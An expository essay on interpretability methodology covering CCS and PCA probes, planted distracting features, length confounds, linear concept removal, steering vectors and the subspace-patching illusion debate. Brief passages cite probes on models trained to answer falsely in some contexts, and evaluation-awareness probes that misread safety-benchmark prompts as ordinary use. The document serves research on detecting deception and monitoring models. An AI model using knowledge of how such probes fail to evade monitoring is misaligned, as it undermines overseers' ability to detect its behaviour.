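"Banana" has an effect even though both texts in a pair contain it and CCS relies on the contrast between them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because the model also represents combinations of features, such as ending in "positive" and containing "Banana". Suppose that along some direction, changing "negative" to "positive" raises the score by 5 in texts with "Banana" but by only 1 in texts with "Shed". Normalisation removes the average change of 3, leaving a difference of +2 in the banana pairs and −2 in the shed pairs. If sentiment produces differences of only +1 and −1, the planted word will be the more prominent contrast.

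The same reasoning shows why CCS often resembles PCA. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along a direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. Both average zero after normalisation, so

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average. The variance is large if the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and if X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on the differences maximises this variance, so it already looks for roughly what the CCS loss describes. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, it was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

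Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that were each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence that CCS and PCA are similar, because two different methods could also agree more often than that if they failed on the same hard questions.

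*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms in the loss. On five datasets where CCS worked well, average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind the method. The confidence term pulled the probes toward directions of high variance, which helps when truth is prominent but hurts when another feature is.

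But CCS and PCA can give very different results. When Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA was only 51% to 56% accurate on three datasets where CCS typically reached 92% to 98%. The consistency term can evidently matter when the intended contrast isn't the direction of greatest variance.

### Repairs and successors

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that existing unsupervised methods couldn't reliably discover a model's knowledge, but that contrast pairs might still be useful for interpretability. In *Discussion*, a forum post about their paper, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with strategies for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident of the same for other methods based on consistency. Burns had suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's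 own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups would help a model predict internet text.

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distractions before looking for a direction. They average the two activations in each pair, which should largely cancel the effect of truth because every pair contains one true and one false text. They then cluster pairs with similar averages and normalise each cluster separately. In the example above, this would put bananas and sheds in different clusters, subtract 5 from the banana differences and 1 from the shed differences, and leave only the effect of sentiment.

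When random words were added to film reviews, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS in Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. A supervised probe reached 0.94. When the added text was Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but PCA hardly changed (0.68 to 0.69). Clustering didn't reduce the sensitivity to prompts.

Cluster normalisation is riskier with thirty texts, because a cluster may contain only five or six. If all the reviews in a cluster happen to be positive, their sentiment shifts every difference by the same amount, and normalisation removes the sentiment signal along with the distracting feature.

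Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with an eigenproblem, which gives the same answer every time because it doesn't depend on random starting values. It looks for directions along which the two activations in a pair nearly cancel when added, relative to how much activations vary along that direction. The eigenvalues also show whether several directions fit this pattern. They found that the datasets on which CCS varied between seeds did not isolate a single contrast. With a planted word, the eigenvalues might show that there are two features, but a person would still have to work out which one is truth.

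Models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts provide more favourable evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) found that both supervised and unsupervised probes in the middle layers generalised well from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts where the model answered truthfully to contexts where it didn't. So an unsupervised probe can find something close to truth when truth is prominent enough.

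The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels instead of a direction. It looks for a set of labels that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. To show the method's limits, the researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and the method was no more accurate than guessing. No method could have inferred such an arbitrary preference from those instructions, but the example shows that labels can agree with one another without being the ones a researcher wants.

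In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and planted a feature in one of the two solutions at random: a character agreeing with it, extra punctuation, or a different tense. The methods did worse when the planted feature was more prominent. The character's agreement was the most prominent and tense the least.

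They also used public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political stance, which were uncorrelated. The prompt specified which one to judge, but most methods found political stance either way. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and combining unsupervised training with labelled examples of an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but no method they tested was reliable. As of 2026, researchers can reduce the influence of some distracting features, but they have no unsupervised method that reliably finds the intended concept when something else is more prominent.

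### A planted-feature test for a small sample

Suppose a researcher has 32 texts, and the first principal component of a model's activations on them seems to represent formality. To test how easily another feature could displace it, the researcher has someone who hasn't seen the scores sort the texts into formal and informal, say 16 of each. The researcher then copies every text and adds "Banana" to half of the copies and "Shed" to the rest. Adding a word to every copy is better than adding one to only half, which would also make the two halves differ in length.

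Each word should go to eight formal texts and eight informal ones. Assigning the words at random is risky with so few texts, because at least ten of the 16 formal texts would get the same word 29% of the time. Balancing the words across authors and text lengths also helps. If the method uses contrast pairs, both texts in a pair need the same word.

The researcher computes the component again from the modified texts and records

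- how well the scores separate formal from informal texts, before and after the change
- how well they separate "Banana" from "Shed"
- the same two results for the next few components and for some random directions
- the accuracy of a probe trained with labels for formality, measured on texts left out of its training.

If accuracy on formality falls, the component may have switched to the planted word, or it may no longer represent anything clear, as seems to have happened with most CCS probes in Mistral-7B. If the researcher chooses the sign after seeing the results, a useless direction will average about 57% on 32 texts, so the baseline should be 57% rather than 50%. If formality has moved to the second component, the method can still find it, but the researcher has to check that component too.

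The researcher should repeat the test with several assignments of the words, and with several random seeds if the method uses them. The report should include every result, because an average of 75% could come from half the probes scoring 100% and the other half 50%. The researcher can also try weaker features, such as extra punctuation or a change of tense, and more natural ones, such as a stated opinion, to get a rough idea of how prominent a feature has to be before the method finds it instead of formality. The result also depends on where the activation is taken, because a word at the end of a text will affect the last token's activation much more than it affects an average over the whole text.

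Passing the test shows that these features don't displace the original direction in this model and these texts, but "formality" could still be the wrong description of that direction. If the formal texts are also longer, a direction that measures only length could be unaffected by the added "Banana"s and still separate the formal texts from the informal ones.

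## Separating the concept from length, format and other correlated properties

Suppose a researcher has 15 formal texts and 15 informal ones, and the first principal component gives the formal texts higher projection scores. The formal texts average 350 words and the informal ones 150, with a standard deviation of 75 words in each group. The scores correlate with length at 0.8.

This looks like evidence that the component represents length, but a component that represented only formality could produce the same correlation. If every formal text scored 1 and every informal text scored 0, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.8 with length, because formality and length have that correlation in these texts. To learn more, the researcher can examine the existing scores more closely, write new texts, or remove a direction from the activations and repeat the analysis. Checking the existing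 scores takes almost no work, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Checking scores against surface properties

The researcher first lists properties that might explain the ranking and records them for every text. The list should normally include length in tokens, the number of line breaks and bullet points, topic, author or website, language, and position in a longer document or conversation. The researcher can code yes/no properties as 1 or 0 and, for a property with several values, such as topic, compare the average score for each value.

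A direction's correlation with length is easier to interpret when compared with the same correlation for other directions. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one entry of a 768-entry text embedding had a correlation of −0.956 with length across 790 texts. For 100 randomly chosen entries, the average size of the correlation was only 0.20, but that is still well above the roughly 0.03 expected for entries unrelated to length. Length evidently affects much of the embedding, so a modest correlation with length wouldn't make a direction unusual.

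With only 30 texts, an unrelated property has about a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.36 or below −0.36. Someone who checks 20 unrelated properties should expect about one to correlate this strongly by chance.

In the example, it helps to calculate the correlation between score and length separately for the formal and informal texts. If the component represents only formality, both correlations should be near zero. If it represents length plus enough noise to bring the overall correlation down to 0.8, the separate correlations should be about 0.62. With 30 texts, the average of the two would usually fall between −0.37 and 0.37 in the first case and between 0.34 and 0.81 in the second, so the sample is just about large enough to distinguish these extremes.

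Thirty texts are too few to measure precisely how much a direction reflects formality and how much it reflects length. If the two properties have a correlation of 0.8, a regression that predicts the scores from both estimates their separate effects only about as precisely as it would from 11 texts in which they are unrelated. Correlations between score and length within each group could also mislead, since the longer formal texts may also be more formal.

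### Baselines that use only the text

Another check that takes little compute is to see how much can be predicted without the model's activations, as Mallavarapu and Gu did with text embeddings. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced activations with counts of short character sequences, giving less weight to sequences that occur in many texts. If a classifier trained on such counts identifies formal texts as well as the direction does, the direction's success is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond wording. The direction could still represent formality, because formality shows in the wording.

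Such a classifier could fit any labels on thirty texts, so a few simple measurements are better for a small sample. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies categories of single tokens, uses six in its baseline, including the token's length, its frequency and whether it begins with a space. It also compares each category with 20 random sets of tokens matched on these properties. A real category that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

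For the 30 texts, a similar control is to shuffle the labels "formal" and "informal" only among texts of similar length, then count how often the gap in scores is at least as large as the real one. This collection can provide only weak evidence, because nearly all the texts over 300 words are formal and nearly all those under 200 are informal, so shuffling within those bands changes almost nothing. Only about three texts of each kind fall in between. The labels of three formal and three informal texts can be assigned in 20 ways, so even a perfect separation in the expected direction would happen by chance 5% of the time.

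### Comparing matched texts

A researcher can write or edit texts to change one property and leave the rest alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to sparse-autoencoder latents that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the combination.

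For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the latents no longer activated. None of the latents passed every test, but this standard is very strict, because a determined search can probably find exceptions to almost any description. The results from inserting words are more worrying, since they suggest that many of the latents mainly detect words like "wait" that are common in written reasoning.

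Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity encourages autoencoders to keep recurring words and lose the more varied aspects of reasoning. In their simplified model, the penalty on active latents shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a reasoning text has a value of 3 for a recurring word and values of 0.3 for each of 100 aspects of the reasoning, which vary from text to text. The two parts have the same overall size, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If the penalty subtracts 1 from each value, the word's value falls to 2 and the other 100 values become zero. Real autoencoders are more complicated, so this is only a possible explanation.

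Changing the wording usually changes the meaning a little. Serbian allows an unusually clean comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other letter by letter. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, June 2026) used this to test latents from Gemma-3-27B. The test had 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each version came with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the poor ones.

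Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. The table gives averages over all the model's layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, about 22 latents were active on each text, so an overlap of 0.39 means that two texts share 12 or 13 latents, and an overlap of 0.13 means that they share about five. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it have little in common except their meaning, so this difference is good evidence that some latents track meaning.

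The descriptions of individual latents did less well. Karne took descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, and kept those that a language model classified as being about content rather than spelling or language. A latent that represents "Olympic athletes" should be active on a sentence about a Polish Paralympic skier in any language. The next table shows how often the latents missed other versions of a sentence.

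| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases and about twice as often as the Russian originals. At layer 16, they missed the Serbian versions only 1.4 times as often as the English paraphrases.

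The way Karne selected the latents increases these ratios. A latent qualified for a sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase closely resembles the English original, and the Russian original resembles the Russian paraphrase, so the selection probably lowered their miss rates more than those of the Serbian versions. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Selecting latents that are active on Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

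The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither was used in the selection. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were otherwise identical. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian Cyrillic, which is plausible but untested.

The model splits the scripts into tokens differently, and Cyrillic needs about 15% more tokens. Karne checked whether sentences with more extra tokens had less overlap between scripts, and found a correlation of only −0.17, which accounts for 3% of the variance. The number of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in overlap. Where the words are split could still affect overlap, and Karne did not repeat the check for the miss rates.

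Some of the misses also reflect problems with the descriptions more than with the latents. Karne read 60 missed sentences and found the described concept, at least partly, in only 58% of them. In the rest, the latent's inactivity matched its description, but the description failed to predict its activity on the English and Russian versions. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent active only on earlier words would count as a miss.

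### Filling in the missing combinations

Matching is most useful when it produces combinations missing from the original data. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 texts of each kind with matched lengths, and then tried it on the two combinations missing from the training data.

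| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of text | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The figures are the share of texts that the probe classified as tests. The first probe had clearly learned the format. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

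Devbunova concludes that a probe trained on all four kinds of text learns the intended concept. The evidence for this is weaker, because all the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognise that collection along with the benchmarks. Filling in a missing combination from a single source can replace one confound with another. The probe also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts are meant to test models.

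Edited texts can also contain accidental clues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten requests originally included an "Answer:" field that the rewriting model had filled in. The first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these fields, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

The 30 texts in the example include no short formal texts and no long informal ones. The researcher could choose six subjects, such as a late delivery or a broken boiler, and have someone write four texts about each: short informal, long informal, short formal and long formal. The table shows average projection scores that would support different interpretations of the direction.

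| Reading | Short informal | Long informal | Short formal | Long formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Length | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Formality and length added together | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Only the combination | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

All four readings predict the same scores for short informal texts and long formal ones, which make up most of the original collection. To measure the effect of formality, the researcher averages the two formal scores and subtracts the average of the two informal ones. The difference is 3.9 if the component represents formality and 0.3 if it represents length.

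The effect of formality is about 2 in each of the last two rows, so the researcher should also look at the separate scores. In the third row, formality adds about 2 at either length. In the fourth row, it adds almost nothing to short texts and 4.0 to long ones, perhaps because the component represents something like contracts, which are both long and formal.

The researcher should compare the formal and informal versions within each subject before averaging. If formality made no difference, the formal versions would score higher on all six subjects only once in 64 tries. With four subjects, this would happen once in 16 tries, which is too often to be convincing.

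Researchers should also check that the long versions don't introduce new topics or formatting. Controlling for length can be a mistake if length is part of the concept. People often make a request more formal by adding polite phrases, so a short formal text may be less typical of formal writing. The comparison would then test something slightly different, which is formality apart from wordiness.

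### Removing the confound's direction

If length has its own direction in the activations, we can remove it and repeat the analysis. When u is a unit vector along that direction, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · u)u

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for regular patterns among word activations, such as the same step leading from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. At the first layer of Gemma-2-2b, the first principal component mostly represented word length, and "Switzerland" was out of place because it is so long. The patterns became much clearer after a projection removed such distracting directions. But Li and colleagues chose the projection using the known relationships between the words, so some improvement was to be expected.

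Removing the length direction is risky when the researcher estimates it from the same confounded texts. Suppose an activation has two entries, tone and length, both measured in standard deviations and with a correlation of 0.8. If we estimate the length direction from how each entry varies with length, we get (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1), because tone also rises with length in these texts. Removing this direction leaves only the score along (0.78, −0.62). This score no longer correlates with length, but its correlation with tone is only 0.6. It would also fall if a text became longer without changing in tone.

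This loss doesn't depend on the method. If tone and length have a correlation of r, any score that is uncorrelated with length in those texts can have a correlation with tone of at most

√(1 − r²)

The limit is 0.6 when r is 0.8, 0.31 when r is 0.95, and zero when r is 1.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that removing a property can give misleading evidence about whether a classifier used it. They trained a classifier to detect number words such as "fifteen", using sentences from a single length category so that it had no reason to rely on length. They then repeatedly trained a probe for length and removed the direction it used. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and it fell faster when number words and length were more strongly correlated. A researcher could have mistaken this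 drop for proof that the classifier had been using length. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because a few removals could leave the classifier more dependent on length than before.

Newer methods remove less from the activations. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares three that prevent any linear classifier from detecting the unwanted property. SAL removes the directions that vary with the property, LEACE does so while changing the activations as little as possible, and SPLICE, which the paper introduces, also preserves the covariance with a concept the researcher wants to keep.

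In one experiment, researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". All three methods they tested greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes, but they also changed the effect of factual gender. Before removal, a one-point rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE.

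SPLICE is also subject to the √(1 − r²) limit. In the example with tone and length, it keeps the covariance with tone by enlarging the scores that remain, which also enlarges any errors in them. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) makes the same predictions whichever of the three methods is used. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

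A safer estimate of the length direction comes from texts in which length and formality are unrelated. The four-way set provides 12 pairs of short and long versions, and subtracting the average short activation from the average long one should give something close to (0, 1). Twelve pairs give only a rough estimate in thousands of dimensions, but more are easy to write because they don't need to vary in formality. The researcher then removes this direction from the original 30 activations and recomputes the principal components. If the first component still separates formal from informal texts, length alone doesn't explain the separation.

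The new scores should still correlate with length in the original texts, because the formal ones are still longer. Forcing that correlation to zero would also remove part of formality. Removing the length direction could also remove some of formality if the model's directions for the two aren't at right angles. If the cosine between them is 0.5, for example, the formality vector would keep 87% of its norm.

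### How much correlation is too much

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested how well different methods handle correlated concepts. They used a set of 382,459 sentences generated from a grammar, with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together, with target correlations from 0 to 1, and trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

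For each concept, one study found the latent or probe whose output matched it best in the training sentences, then measured the match again on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. Without the second measurement, a latent for science could get a high score as a latent for positive sentiment if the two concepts were correlated in the training sentences.

Probes trained with labels did best up to a correlation of 0.9. Their scores were stable up to 0.5 and then declined, as did those of SpADE, an autoencoder designed for concepts with more varied shapes. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, had stable scores even at a correlation of 1. They were the best, or close to the best, of the methods that don't use labels.

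Success at a correlation of 1 is surprising, and Mueller and colleagues say that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. Their sampling may explain the result. They describe keeping an even mix of sentiments in sentences outside science, so the data would still have included positive sentences about other subjects.

Their conclusion that correlations matter little unless they are nearly perfect is also less reassuring for small samples. At a correlation of 0.9, two evenly split yes/no properties would disagree in about 19,000 of the generated sentences, but in only one or two of 30 texts.

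Earlier work on networks that learn to separate the factors behind their data was less encouraging about methods without labels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models and found that existing methods mixed correlated factors together, though a few labels could realign them afterwards. But *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) showed that even with full labels, no method can store correlated factors in completely independent parts of a representation. It therefore recommends requiring independence only among examples that share the same value of the other factor, much like checking the correlation with length separately for formal and informal texts.

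If two properties always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which one a component measures. Suppose every formal text has exactly 350 words and every informal one exactly 150. A component that adds 4 points for formality and ignores length gives the same scores as one that adds 0.02 points per word above 150 and ignores formality. A component that combines the two, adding 2 points for formality and 0.01 per word above 150, also gives those scores, as do some more complicated rules.

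Causal inference has a related requirement called positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from those that are impossible. Short formal texts are missing from the example only because nobody collected any, so the researcher can write some, but nobody can write a 350-word haiku. If a direction separates haiku from long essays, the researcher can compare haiku with other short poems to see whether length alone explains the scores, but can't test how a long haiku would score.

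## Testing a description by changing the activations

A researcher can test whether a model uses a direction when it writes by changing the activations along that direction while the model runs and seeing what happens to the output. Projection scores can show that a direction tracks formality, but not that the model uses it, because activations carry a lot of information from the input and later layers may leave much of it unused.

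A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the difference. It takes a number x, computes the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. A probe on h₁ would predict x perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on h₁.

### Adding, removing and swapping

There are three common ways to change an activation h along a direction d of length 1.

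Steering: h′ = h + λd

Removal: h′ = h − (h · d)d

Swapping: h′ = h + (g · d − h · d)d

In steering, λ is the strength of the push. Removal sets the projection score to zero, but if zero is an unusual score, setting it to its average over ordinary texts is better. Swapping, also called patching, replaces the score with that of another text, whose activation is g. The table shows what each method does to the toy network when x = 1, with λ = 2 and a swap from x = 5. Without any change, the output is 1.

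| Direction | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 5 | Output after steering | After removal | After swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Only h₃ both tracks x and affects the output. Steering along h₂ has the largest effect, although the score on h₂ never varies in normal use. Steering alone therefore can't show that a direction explains how ordinary texts differ. The same concern applies to learned perturbations. If removing a direction doesn't change the output, that isn't conclusive either, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

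### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to the activations will change what a model writes, so the first control is to steer along random directions with the same λ. If the tested direction were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing formality more than all of 19 random directions.

Removing a random direction is a weak control, because random directions carry little of the variance. In 3,000 dimensions, removing a component with 25% of the variance changes a typical activation about 27 times as much as removing a random direction. Removing other directions with similar variance is a fairer control.

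The researcher should also try several strengths, both positive and negative. If the description is right, formality should rise steadily with λ and fall when λ is negative. The strengths should stay close to the normal range of scores. If informal texts score around 1 and formal ones around 5, a shift of 4 is reasonable, but the result of a shift of 40 would be weak evidence about normal behaviour.

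Finally, the researcher should measure aspects of the output that the description doesn't cover, such as grammar, length and answers to factual questions. If a direction makes text more formal but also makes the model give the wrong capital for France, it probably affects more than its description covers.

### Good descriptions with weak effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using a sample of 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases that activated their neurons.

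Huang and colleagues then gave the model tasks that depend on a concept, such as naming the year after a given one. Suppose the model reads a prompt about 2023, but some of its neurons are set to the values they would have for a prompt about 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers chose neurons by their description scores, at random, or by how much more active they were on relevant words than on others. On most tasks, changing the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as changing random ones, and far less than changing those chosen by activity.

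The poor results may be partly due to using neurons, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. But the neurons chosen by activity came from the same layers, and in the first layer, the 20% most closely related to the concept accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions mostly didn't identify them.

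A description can perfectly explain how a direction ranks examples and still be wrong about what steering along it does. Suppose the model represents each unit of formality by adding (1, 0) to the activation, and each unit of length by adding (0.6, 0.8). Scores along (0.8, −0.6) depend only on formality, because that direction is perpendicular to the length vector. But moving the activation one unit along it adds 1.25 units of formality and subtracts 0.75 units of length. To change formality alone, we would have to steer along (1, 0), but scores along that direction also rise with length.

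Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents rely on the latents' activity, which may be a poor guide to how well they steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found an absolute correlation of 0.49 between how closely other latents' directions crowded a latent's direction and how easily that latent could steer a 9-billion-parameter model. A measure based on which latents were active together was much less useful, largely because 59 of 75 latents were never active on the 99 reference prompts. Someone with thirty texts would probably have the same problem.

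### Averages that hide opposite effects

If steering raises a measure of formality by 4 on six prompts and lowers it by 2 on four others, the average effect is +1.6. That looks like moderate success, even though steering reduced formality on 40% of the prompts.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found many such cases in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It used 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a particular behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. For each dataset, it computed a steering vector by averaging the activation differences within 250 contrast pairs. The outcome was the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the answer showing the behaviour minus that of the other answer.

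Steering increased this difference on average but reduced it for about a third of the questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Building the vectors from seven different prompt formats didn't solve the problem. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines as low as 0.07 across formats. Their average effects were similar, but their effects on individual questions were sometimes negatively correlated. So two different directions can have similar average effects while affecting different examples.

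It makes sense to report how many prompts move each way and look for what the exceptions have in common. If steering makes emails more formal and stories less formal, "formality" may describe a dataset-level direction.

### Predicting which directions steer reliably

Two properties of the training pairs predicted reliable steering in the Llama study. One was how closely the differences within pairs agreed in direction, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. The other was how well the steering direction separated the two groups of activations:

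d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √(½(s₁² + s₂²))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups' projection scores, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 4, d′ is 2.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared four predictors of steerability across six models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as how much the difference in logits rose per unit of λ on new questions. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the sum of their total variances. The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

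| Property of the training activations | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 |
| Average cosine between differences and steering vector | 0.63–0.82 |
| How easily a flat boundary separates the groups in a few random dimensions | 0.47–0.76 |
| Number of dimensions that the differences occupy | 0.16–0.39 |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and controlling for the layer or the dataset made little difference. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one. Steering may therefore often fail because the estimated direction contains too much of something other than the concept. They stress that this evidence is only correlational. They also tested only multiple-choice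 answers, so strong steering could still have damaged the model's ordinary writing.

A high ratio doesn't rule out a confound. In the artificial data, the other features varied independently of the concept, but if formal texts are also longer, the difference in length can increase the ratio. For example, groups that differ by 2 in tone have a squared distance of 4, which rises to 8 if they also differ by 2 in length.

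These measures can also be misleadingly high in small samples. If the differences within 30 pairs were pure noise, their average cosine with their own mean would still be about 1/√30, or 0.18. Comparing each difference with the mean of the other 29 avoids this problem.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues built their toy network to show that a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines h₁ and h₂. Its scores track x because of h₁, and changing them affects the output because of h₂. Swapping along it from x = 5 into x = 1 turns the activation (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping along h₃ gives the same output. Removing either direction gives an output of 0, so removal doesn't expose the problem either.

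In normal use, h₂ is always zero, so x never passes through it. The swap creates a new pathway for x instead of revealing the existing one. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "causally disconnected" and h₂ "dormant", and call the result an interpretability illusion.

They also looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". To find a direction for the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran the search inside one feed-forward layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name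 on average.

| What the swap changed | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction in the feed-forward layer removed nearly half of the preference, but swapping everything in the layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect also disappeared when the swap left out the part of the direction that can't influence the output. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything computed so far for a token has to pass through it.

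Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also classify sound explanations as illusions. They applied it to h₃, which both sides accept as carrying x. The output weights in the toy network are (0, 2, 1), so the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they swapped from x = 5 into x = 1 along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, the output was only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion by this standard.

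That result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, the output is 5 again. Neither version of the test correctly separates the good direction from the bad one, because the same calculation for the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it.

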